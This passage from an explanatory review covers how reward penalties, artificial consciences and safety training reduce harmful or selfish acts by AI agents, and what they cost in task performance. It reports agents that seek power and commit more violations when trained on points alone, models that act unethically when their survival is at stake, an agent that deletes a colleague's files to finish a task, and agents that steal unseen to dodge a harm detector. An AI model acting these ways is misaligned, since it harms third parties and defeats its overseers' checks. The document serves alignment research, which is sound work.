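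In the table, points are a percentage of those available. Violations and power-seeking are measured against an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Test-time shaping, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
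| Test-time shaping, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Language model with an ordinary prompt | 12.8 | 104 | 101 |
| Language model with an ethical prompt | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |

Training on points alone made the agent commit 62% more violations than random play. Adding an artificial conscience removed about nine tenths of that excess and lowered the score by 7%. Test-time shaping at α = 0.5 removed slightly more of the excess but lowered the score by 47%. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that test-time shaping produces better-aligned agents than training with a conscience. It did result in fewer total violations, but the further reduction of 6 points came with a game score 12 percentage points lower.

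Test-time shaping compares better when the designer cares about one particular harm. Each shaped agent targeted a single kind of harm, and the totals average over these agents. At α = 1, the killing score was 50, compared with 102 for the agent with a conscience, but the shaped agent earned no more points than random play. At α = 0.5, the deception score was 79, compared with 98.

The mixing formula suggests why the agent lost so many points. If a scene offers four choices that are about equally harmless, the classifier gives each a probability of about 0.25. At α = 0.5, an agent that would otherwise always make the best choice then makes it only 62.5% of the time. The method therefore adds random moves even where there is no harm to prevent. A penalty on flagged actions doesn't affect the choice among harmless ones, which may be why the agent lost far fewer points with the conscience.

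Test-time shaping lets a designer adjust the balance, or target a different harm, without retraining the agent. It can also undo restraint the agent learned in training. When Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the classifier's preference, agents trained with a conscience deceived and killed nearly as often as agents trained only on points. Reducing one harm can also increase another. Killing tended to rise as deception and spying fell, and vice versa, probably because the games often offer lying as the alternative to violence.

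Both language-model entries in the table are LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, choosing actions without any training on the games. Adding an ethical statement to the prompt lowered violations by about 6% and points by less than half a percentage point. The model stole less often but deceived just as much. It played little better than chance with either prompt, so it had almost no task success to lose, and the result is a poor guide to the much stronger models released since.

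### Rewarding a model for not betraying a cooperator

Language models don't reliably avoid selfish acts without further training. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested them in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public-goods game where the highest payoff required an unethical act, such as breaking a contract. The models did not consistently choose the ethical option, and more capable models were not generally more ethical. Their choices depended more on the type of game and on whether their survival was at stake.

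Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, changed the reward directly. They fine-tuned a small language model, meaning that they gave an already trained model further training, while it played the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In this version, the same two players meet over many rounds. One reward penalises betrayal:

r′ = −p if the agent defects after its partner cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise

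Another is the joint payoff, r + r_other, which is a social weight of 1.

Tennant and colleagues call the first deontological, because it depends on whether an act breaks a rule, and the second utilitarian, because it depends on the act's results for everyone. They also tested an ordinary event penalty, which kept the game's points and subtracted the betrayal penalty from them.

The rewards favour different behaviour towards a selfish partner. Suppose they are applied to the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting earns a player 1 point and cooperating gives its partner 3. An agent rewarded with the joint payoff should cooperate even with a partner that always defects, although it earns 0 points per round instead of 1. The betrayal penalty does not apply after a partner has defected, so an agent that receives both the game's points and this penalty can defect in return without being penalised.

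Tennant and colleagues also tested whether a moral reward could undo selfish habits. They trained the model on the game's points, then switched to a moral reward, and the model unlearned its selfish strategy. This matters because designers often have to correct a model that has already learned to exploit others.

They measured the agents' choices and their moral regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the moral reward it could have earned. They did not measure the game points the agents lost, but the payoffs above indicate how large that loss could be. Against a partner that always cooperates, an agent earns 1 point less per round by cooperating than by defecting. Against a partner that starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's last move, an agent earns 30 points over ten rounds by cooperating and only 13 by defecting. The same moral training can therefore lower the agent's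 task return with one partner and raise it with another. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* notes that studies of moral training have found both more cooperation and greater vulnerability to self-interested partners.

Some of the moral strategies carried over to four other two-player games with different payoffs. But the fine-tuned models could fail when Tennant and colleagues swapped the names of the actions or the order of the payoff table. This suggests that the models had partly learned to pick a label or position rather than to avoid betrayal. *MoralReason* (2025) also argues that good results in the new games are weak evidence that the models learned a general principle, because they were trained so much and the test games were so similar to the training game.

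*Pedagogical Games* reports broader transfer. A language model trained only on numerical games with no moral language took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only after training on repeated public-goods games, not after training on two-player reciprocity games, the family that includes the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. The games also had to match the model's ability. The 35% figure doesn't measure the trade-off, because task success could have fallen too.

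### Penalising harmful steps in practical work

*RLVP*, by Bojie Li of Pine AI and Noah Shi of the University of Washington, penalises harmful steps by agents that do practical jobs. As in Çağatan and Zhao's island grid, training reinforces attempts that score above their group's average. If four attempts all fail and score 0, none beats the average, so the agent learns nothing from them.

A penalty changes this. Suppose one of the four failed attempts deletes files it shouldn't, and the designer deducts 1 point. The average falls to −0.25, so that attempt is 0.75 below average and the other three are 0.25 above. The agent learns to stop deleting files. But if one of the other three attempts did nothing, training also reinforces doing nothing. When Li and Shi trained agents with a penalty but no reward for finishing the task, success fell to zero in every run.

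The full method keeps the reward for finishing and attaches the penalty to the specific action that broke a rule. It also adds points for steps that follow the rules, such as checking a required condition before acting. Training includes a few scripted examples of good conduct, and the designers phase out the extra rewards and penalties once the agent complies. Without the scripted examples and the points for compliance, the agents did not reliably finish their tasks while obeying the rules.

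In simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents rewarded only for finishing the task broke a rule in nearly every episode. With the full method, violations fell almost to zero and task success stayed high, in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On TerminalBench, where agents type real commands into a computer, harmful actions fell from 3.71 per episode to 0.66. Productive commands rose from about 4 per episode to 13, so the agents had not become passive. Success rates on TerminalBench, given earlier, were too low to show whether the penalty affected them.

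Li and Shi deliberately chose rules that don't determine whether the agent can finish its task, such as checking a record before changing it, so following them should cause almost no loss in task performance. The simulated tasks are good evidence that an agent can learn such rules without losing task success, but an agent that could finish only by taking something from another person would have to choose between finishing the task and acting unselfishly.

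Penalties can also make an agent avoid actions that harm no one. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties for using tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, may discourage an agent from trying them early in training. The agent can then learn to avoid tools altogether instead of learning when they help.

### What researchers mean by an alignment tax

Most measurements of lost capability in language models concern safety training in general. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax or safety tax, a concept that *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a difference between two test scores:

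alignment tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

The score comes from tests of general ability, such as mathematics or reading comprehension. A negative difference means that the model improved. Like the total loss of task return in Craftax, the difference doesn't separate the loss that safe behaviour requires from the loss caused by poor training.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. All three started from the same ordinary model, and further training in reasoning had made them better at hard problems but more willing to answer harmful questions.

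Huang and colleagues then trained each model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, going through them five times. They used two such training sets. In one, every response had the same brief chain of thought followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long chains of thought. The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

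| Model | Before safety training | After brief refusals | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 58.6% correct, 60.4% harmful | 35.4% correct, 0.8% harmful | 51.5% correct, 30.8% harmful |
| DeepSeek | 55.6% correct, 50.7% harmful | 40.4% correct, 6.3% harmful | 54.6% correct, 42.1% harmful |
| LIMO | 49.5% correct, 29.5% harmful | 34.9% correct, 1.2% harmful | 41.4% correct, 30.5% harmful |

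The original model scored 40.4% on GPQA before reasoning training. Training on brief refusals therefore erased all the gains the three models had made from reasoning training. Every example showed the same short chain of thought, so the models may have learned to think briefly about everything, including science questions.

SafeChain usually lowered accuracy less but also prevented fewer harmful answers. It lowered LIMO's accuracy by 8 percentage points without reducing its harmful answers. The DeepSeek model's accuracy fell by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain affected this model less because a closely related model had written the examples.

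s1.1's average score on GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% after training on brief refusals and to 56.3% after training on SafeChain. The smaller loss is uncertain because one of the mathematics tests, AIME, has only 30 questions, and three more wrong answers on it account for nearly half of that loss. SafeChain's creators had reported that it improved some reasoning scores.

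These losses arise differently from those in the battery world. A robot that leaves the ninth battery gives up 0.2 points, however well the designer trains it. But a model that refuses to help with a crime can still solve every mathematics problem, because refusing doesn't require it to get any of them wrong. The whole loss on the reasoning tests therefore comes from how training changed the network, and better training could in principle remove it.

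### How much of the tax is avoidable?

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable sacrifice of general performance. It describes earlier work in which training on human preferences weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models reduced these losses more than the other remedies tested, but did not eliminate them.

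Later papers are more cautious about calling the loss inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall as the other rises. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the loss as partly recoverable and sometimes a gain. The earlier results show only that particular training methods reduce capability, not that every method must.

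Several groups have tried to prevent the damage. *Mitigating Safety Tax* lists methods that improve the safety examples and one that freezes the parts of the network most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) first trains the model to reason about safety, then selects training questions of moderate difficulty, and finally uses several automatically checked rewards meant to protect both safety and general ability.

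*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) intervenes much earlier, by adding synthetic text about AI behaviour to the data from which the model first learns language. It reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities, which is encouraging for safety training broadly. But the method does not penalise selfish acts during a task, so the result does not show how such a penalty would affect task performance.

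Tests of refusal can also miss selfish acts. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) separates three requirements for an agent: doing the task, staying within the authority its user has granted, and resisting attempts by outsiders to control it. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent does so by deleting a colleague's files. The request was harmless, so the agent was right to accept it. A test that checks only whether the agent refuses or complies would therefore record no failure, even though the agent completed the task at the colleague's expense.

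## How can a designer choose the size of the change?

Researchers have mostly set the weight on the prosocial term by hand, or tried several values and kept one that worked. A designer can instead calculate the smallest weight that makes harmless behaviour the best policy, or estimate from human data how much weight people give to others. The calculation is exact only in small worlds, and the one study that took a weight from human data gives little reason to trust the result. Most designers will still have to search by experiment, but the calculation gives them a starting value.

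### The smallest weight that is enough

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, score each policy on its task return T and on its ethics. The ethical score adds up penalties for breaking norms and rewards for praiseworthy acts. Turning the sign round makes it a measure of harm, H, on which a good deed counts as negative harm. The designer wants the agent to learn the policy with the highest task return among those that do the least harm. If that policy scores T* and H*, it beats every more harmful policy when:

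T* − wH* > T − wH

This rearranges to:

w > (T − T*) / (H − H*)

For each more harmful policy, the fraction is the task return the agent gains per extra unit of harm. The weight has to exceed all of these fractions, so it only needs to be just above the largest one.

In the earlier example, the harmful policy has a task return of 10 and a harm of 10, the moderate policy has 7 and 6, and the harmless policy has 5 and 0. The fraction is (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5 for the harmful policy and (7 − 5)/6 ≈ 0.33 for the moderate one. The weight must be above the larger fraction, 0.5.

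Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a large enough weight always exists in a finite world, provided that some policy is fully ethical. Such a world has a finite number of policies that assign one fixed action to each state, and at least one of them is optimal at any weight. Each harmful policy among them scores below a fully ethical one once the weight is large enough, so the designer can choose a weight large enough to rule out all of them.

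Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the policies that are best at some weight.
2. Pick the one that does the least harm.
3. Solve the inequality for the smallest weight at which that policy wins.

*Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a companion paper by the same team, shows that the last step needs only the two least harmful policies from the first step. This shortcut works because the first step has already removed policies that don't score highest at any weight, like the moderate one. A designer who skipped that step and compared the harmless policy with the moderate one would get a weight of 0.33, which is too low. Even at a weight of 0.4, the harmful policy scores 6 and the harmless one only 5.

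### Rubbish in the way

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on the Public Civility Game. An agent walks to a goal and finds rubbish blocking its path, while a second agent with fixed behaviour walks beside it. The first agent earns 20 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step that doesn't reach it. It loses 10 ethical points for throwing the rubbish at the other agent and gains 10 for pushing it into a bin.

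| What the agent does | Task return | Norm penalties | Rewards for good deeds | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | w is below 0.24 |
| Moves it without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | w is between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Puts it in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | w is above 0.7 |

A designer who only wants to prevent the selfish act needs a weight just above 0.24. Getting the agent to bin the rubbish as well requires a weight almost three times as large.

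These thresholds depend heavily on discounting. With the companion paper's discount factor of 0.7, the task returns match those of an agent that reaches the goal on its fourth, fifth or sixth step, so the two considerate policies take only one and two extra steps. Without discounting, the agent would lose 1 point for each extra step and each ethical event would count for the full 10, so any weight above 0.1 would be enough. A designer who calculated the weight without discounting and then trained with a factor of 0.7 would choose a weight seven times too small.

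Randomness also affects how large the weight must be. In the companion paper's version, the other agent sometimes hesitates on its first step, so the expected penalty for throwing the rubbish is only 5, and throwing it remains the best policy up to a weight of 0.52.

As a check, the team trained an agent in this version at a weight of 0.71, using Q-learning, a standard method that stores a separate estimate for every state and action. The agent learned to use the bin within 1,500 episodes. But at that weight, using the bin scores 2.294, only about 0.5% more than the next-best policy, which scores 2.282 (a task return of 1.43 plus 0.71 times an ethical score of 1.2). Q-learning can detect such a small difference in a tiny grid, but an agent with a neural network might easily settle on the wrong policy.

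A designer can allow for this with a margin. If training ends at most ε below the best possible score, the weight should satisfy:

w > (T − T* + ε) / (H − H*)

for every more harmful policy. With ε = 0.5, the smallest safe weight in the three-policy example rises from 0.5 to 0.55.

### What the designer must know in advance

The exact calculation requires a list of every state and the probability of each outcome of each action. Finding the policies that are best for at least one weight takes on the order of n log n times as much computing as solving the task once, where n is the number of such policies.

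The calculation also assumes that the measure of harm is correct. Under the orchard penalty, the agent that steals unseen has no recorded violations and earns more than the honest one. The algorithm would therefore choose stealing unseen as the best "harmless" policy and calculate the deduction that guarantees it earns the most reward.

A fully ethical policy must also exist, which under the 2021 definition means a single policy that does best on both norms and good deeds. No such policy exists if the agent can perform a good deed only by breaking a norm. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes such a conflict. A delivery robot crosses a narrow bridge, and people sometimes fall into the water. The robot should rescue them and should not knock anyone off the bridge, but a person may be standing between it and someone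 who is drowning.

The designer must also decide where the inequality has to hold. The 2021 paper requires it in every state, while the companion paper requires it only in the starting states. A policy that is best from the starting states is also best from every state it can reach from them, so requiring the inequality in every state matters when the agent strays from that policy or starts somewhere else. Real agents do both, which is a reason to check every state.

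Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) argue in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* that calculating a weight is useful even when the designer has already found the policy they want and could install it. Other people may train their own agents in the environment, with algorithms the designer doesn't control, and a sufficient weight built into the reward still makes ethical behaviour the best policy for those agents.

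### Several agents and larger worlds

When several agents learn at once, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so the calculation must aim for a Nash equilibrium instead of a single best policy. Rodríguez Soto, López Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2023) extended the guarantee to a particular family of multi-agent games. Their main example was the Ethical Gathering Game, where agents collect apples to survive and can donate spare ones to a shared box. Mayoral-Macau (2025) explains in *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments* that the exact method scaled so badly that the game had to be shrunk to a 3 × 4 grid with two agents.

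Mayoral-Macau and colleagues replaced the exact calculation with a trial-and-error search, and ran it on a full-sized map with five agents and more than 10⁶⁴ states. Each agent needs 40 apples to survive. Efficient agents succeed in 85% of their attempts to pick an apple, and inefficient agents in 15%. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it gathers, and loses 1 for each donation and 1 for each step it spends below 40 apples. The ethical part of the reward gives it 0.7 points for donating a spare apple and takes away 1 for taking from the box when it already has enough.

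To find the weight, the team first trained a reference group with an algorithm that always puts the ethical score ahead of the task. They then trained ordinary agents with the ethical score weighted at 5, the middle of a range from 0 to 10. If the new group's total ethical return came within 4 points of the reference group's, they tried a smaller weight, and otherwise a larger one. Each test halved the remaining range, and they stopped when it was narrower than 0.2.

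With two efficient agents out of five, weights of 5 and 2.5 passed, and weights of 1.25, 1.88, 2.19 and 2.34 failed, so the search ended at 2.5. With four efficient agents, it ended at 1.72. Weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' task return and barely improved their ethical return.

The team then trained new agents at the chosen weights with a different algorithm, in which each agent learns independently.

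| Share of episodes in which all five agents survived | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | 10% | 66% |
| Reference group | 100% | 99% |
| New agents at the chosen weight | 100% | 98% |

The weights therefore worked for an algorithm that the search had not used. But the survival rates do not show that the inefficient agent did worse at its task. In the world with four efficient agents, its task return was −18.1, compared with −7.9 in the reference group, while the efficient agents did slightly better than before. The inefficient agent usually reached 40 apples in the end, but it probably spent longer below that level. The search could not detect this because it compared only the total ethical return of all five agents.

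The search has other weak points. Each test relied on one training run, so an unlucky run could rule out the half of the range that contained the right weight. The weight chosen also depends on the tolerance of 4 points, which is more than a tenth of the reference group's ethical return in the second world. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues require only that at least one equilibrium of the new game is ethical, so agents could still settle into a selfish one, as they can in a Stag Hunt, although these groups did not.

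Each search took six training runs averaging 70 million steps, plus one for the reference group. A quick estimate could have shortened the search. A donation loses the agent 1 point and earns it 0.7w, where w is the weight, so donating gives a net gain when w exceeds 1/0.7, or 1.43. If donating also takes up a step in which an efficient agent could have gathered 0.85 apples on average, w has to exceed 1.85/0.7, or 2.64. The two weights from the search, 1.72 and 2.5, lie between these figures. *Safety embedding* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025), a report on work in progress, applies the same approach to tasks with a safety objective.

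### Taking the weight from human guilt

A minimum weight is useful when the designer wants no avoidable harm. If the designer wants an agent to care about others roughly as much as people do, the designer needs a measurement of how much people care about others.

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, took the size of their change from a brain-imaging dataset collected by Gädeke, Willems and colleagues (2026) for *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*. Participants in that study repeatedly chose between a safe sum of money and a lottery with equal chances of a high and a low payout. Sometimes they chose only for themselves, and sometimes their choice also applied to a partner, who had a separate draw in the lottery. In other rounds the partner appeared to choose for both, but a simple program made the decisions.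 Participants rated their happiness every two rounds. They were less happy after a low payout for the partner if they had chosen the lottery themselves, which Gädeke and colleagues interpret as guilt.

Mehta and Shah fitted their own statistical model to the happiness ratings. They estimated how much happiness changed after a partner's bad outcome, once for the participant's own choices and once for the partner's, and took the difference, 1.118, as the guilt weight. They then trained two agents that took turns choosing for both. Apart from a scaling factor, an agent that chose the lottery received:

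r′ = r − w × max(0, EV − r_partner)

EV is the lottery's average payout. Suppose the lottery is equally likely to pay EV + h or EV − h. The agent loses nothing if the partner gets the high payout, and loses w × h if the partner gets the low one, which falls short of EV by h. The expected penalty is therefore w × h/2.

In Mehta and Shah's lotteries, h averaged about 15, so the expected penalty is 7.5 × w. A well-trained agent with w = 1 should choose a typical lottery only if its average payout exceeds the safe sum by more than 7.5 points. The required difference is 3.75 points with w = 0.5 and about 8.4 with w = 1.118.

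| Weight | Safe choices | Reported welfare | Average penalty per episode | Welfare with the penalty added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 22.67 | 0 | 22.67 |
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 20.38 | 2.15 | 22.52 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 20.14 | 3.11 | 23.24 |
| 1.118 | 45.9% | 18.40 | 2.86 | 21.26 |

People chose the safe option 48.4% of the time when a partner was involved. The agents with the human-derived weight came closest to that rate, and Mehta and Shah conclude that a weight based on the scale of a human moral signal can improve on one that designers choose.

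The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. A larger expected penalty makes the safe option better in more rounds, so the share of safe choices should rise with the weight, regardless of how the weight was chosen. The human-derived weight was the largest of the four, and it still produced a slightly lower share of safe choices than people made. If the trend between the last two rows continued, a weight of about 1.17 would match the human share. A designer could find that weight by tuning it directly to the human choices, without data on happiness.

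The estimate of 1.118 is also very uncertain. Its standard error is 7.39, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −13 to 16 and includes every other weight in the table. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the coefficient is not statistically significant (p = 0.44) and treat it as a starting assumption. Gädeke and colleagues found a significant guilt effect in the same experiment using a different model (p = 0.0045). The effect may well be real, but its size is too uncertain to base a weight on.

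The units don't match either. The coefficient measures points of happiness, on a scale from 0 to 100, per bad outcome for the partner, but the agent's reward multiplies it by the size of the partner's shortfall. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have produced a weight of about 0.11, and the agents would have behaved almost selfishly.

It's also unclear whether the human rate of 48.4% reflects guilt. In the brain-imaging group, people chose the lottery about as often for themselves alone as with a partner (p = 0.82). A separate group outside the scanner was only slightly more cautious with a partner. Many people dislike risk even when nobody else is involved, whereas these agents maximised their average reward. The guilt penalty may have made the agents choose more like people because it had the same effect as an ordinary dislike of risk.

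The welfare figures probably overstate how much the penalty reduced the agents' earnings. When the penalty's weight rose from 0 to 0.5, only about one choice in twenty changed, yet reported welfare fell by 2.29, close to the average penalty of 2.15. This suggests that the researchers subtracted the penalty before measuring welfare. With the penalty added back, welfare falls by about 6%, rather than 19%, as the weight rises from 0 to 1.118.

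The highest corrected figure, at a weight of 1, is probably due to chance or imperfect training. Both players face the same lottery, so a selfish agent that picks the option with the higher average payout also maximises the pair's total, and no penalty can improve on that. Each weight also had only one training run. Picking the option with the higher average payout is not a selfish act, because the partner gains as much on average as the agent does. Mehta and Shah's penalty makes agents more cautious on a partner's behalf, which is different from stopping them from taking what a partner needs.

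### Setting and checking a weight by experiment

When the world is too large for an exact calculation, a designer can use the same reasoning to set up an experiment.

1. **Estimate what a selfish act is worth to the agent.** Train one agent on the task reward alone and another with a penalty large enough to stop the act, then divide the lost task return by the number of violations prevented. For the battery robot this gives 1.4/4 = 0.35 per battery. In Craftax it gives 5.2 points for about 2.4 kills, or 2.2 per kill, close to the 2.5 that Singh and colleagues estimated. If the penalised agent has stopped doing its job, as many did in the café, a shield that blocks the act during training makes a better comparison. If the detector catches only some of the violations, divide the result by the share it catches.

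2. **Try widely spaced weights around the estimate.** The estimate is an average, and some acts are worth more. With deductions of 0.175, 0.35, 0.7 and 1.4, the battery robot takes nine, seven, five and five batteries. The estimate itself leaves two violations, because the sixth and seventh batteries are worth 0.5 and 0.4. Doubling it removes both, and doubling it again changes nothing, so 0.7 is a sensible choice. Train several agents at each weight to see how much the results vary by chance.

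3. **Report task return and harm separately, for each party.** Leave the penalty out of the task return, and don't rely on a total that could hide losses like those of the inefficient apple gatherer.

4. **Inspect the worst episodes.** Look at the share of episodes that exceed the acceptable limit and at the average harm in the worst tenth. A clean record is weak evidence if the test is short. After 300 episodes without a violation, the true rate could still be about 1%, by a standard statistical rule that puts the upper limit at roughly three divided by the number of episodes.

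5. **Look for harms that the detector omits.** Measure what happens to the other parties by some means that doesn't depend on the detector, such as counting the apples left on the neighbour's trees, and watch recordings of the agent. Repeat the check with a larger network or longer training, since a more capable agent may find a way round a penalty that worked before.

The results of the second step also give a test of whether training has gone wrong. Suppose the best policy has task return T₁ and harm H₁ at one weight, and T₂ and H₂ at a larger weight w₂. The second policy must score at least as well as the first at w₂, which means:

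T₁ − T₂ ≤ w₂ × (H₁ − H₂)

When a designer raises the penalty for harm, a well-trained agent never gives up more task return than the new penalty per unit of harm multiplied by the reduction in harm. In Craftax, deducting 1 point per kill prevented about 1.4 kills per episode, so the agent should have lost at most about 1.4 points of task return, but it lost 1.8. The excess of 0.4 could mean little, because the kill counts are rough and the agent discounted its rewards. A much larger excess would suggest that the agent had failed to learn its task under the new reward.

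A designer should repeat the procedure after changing the task reward. If every task reward doubles and the measure of harm stays the same, the weight has to double as well.

### Fixed weight, adaptive penalty or per-episode budget

A fixed weight suits a designer who wants as little harm as possible, has a reliable detector and can estimate what the selfish act is worth. Above the highest threshold, the exact weight makes little difference to a well-trained agent, unless the penalty is so large that it stops the agent from learning. A fixed weight also suits an environment that other people will use, because they can train agents in it with any ordinary algorithm.

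An adaptive penalty is more convenient when the designer can say how much harm is acceptable on average but doesn't know what the selfish act is worth to the agent, or expects its value to change as the agent improves. An average limit makes sense only if a good episode can make up for a bad one. The designer should watch the size of the penalty during training. If it stays near zero, the limit is too loose to affect the agent. If it stays at its maximum while violations remain above the limit, either the limit is impossible to meet or the agent hasn't learned how to meet it.

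A per-episode budget is better when each episode affects different people, since restraint in one home doesn't help the residents of another. In Craftax, though, agents seemed harder to train under this rule when the budget was large. If even one violation would be unacceptable, none of these rules is enough on its own, and the designer should add a shield that blocks the act.
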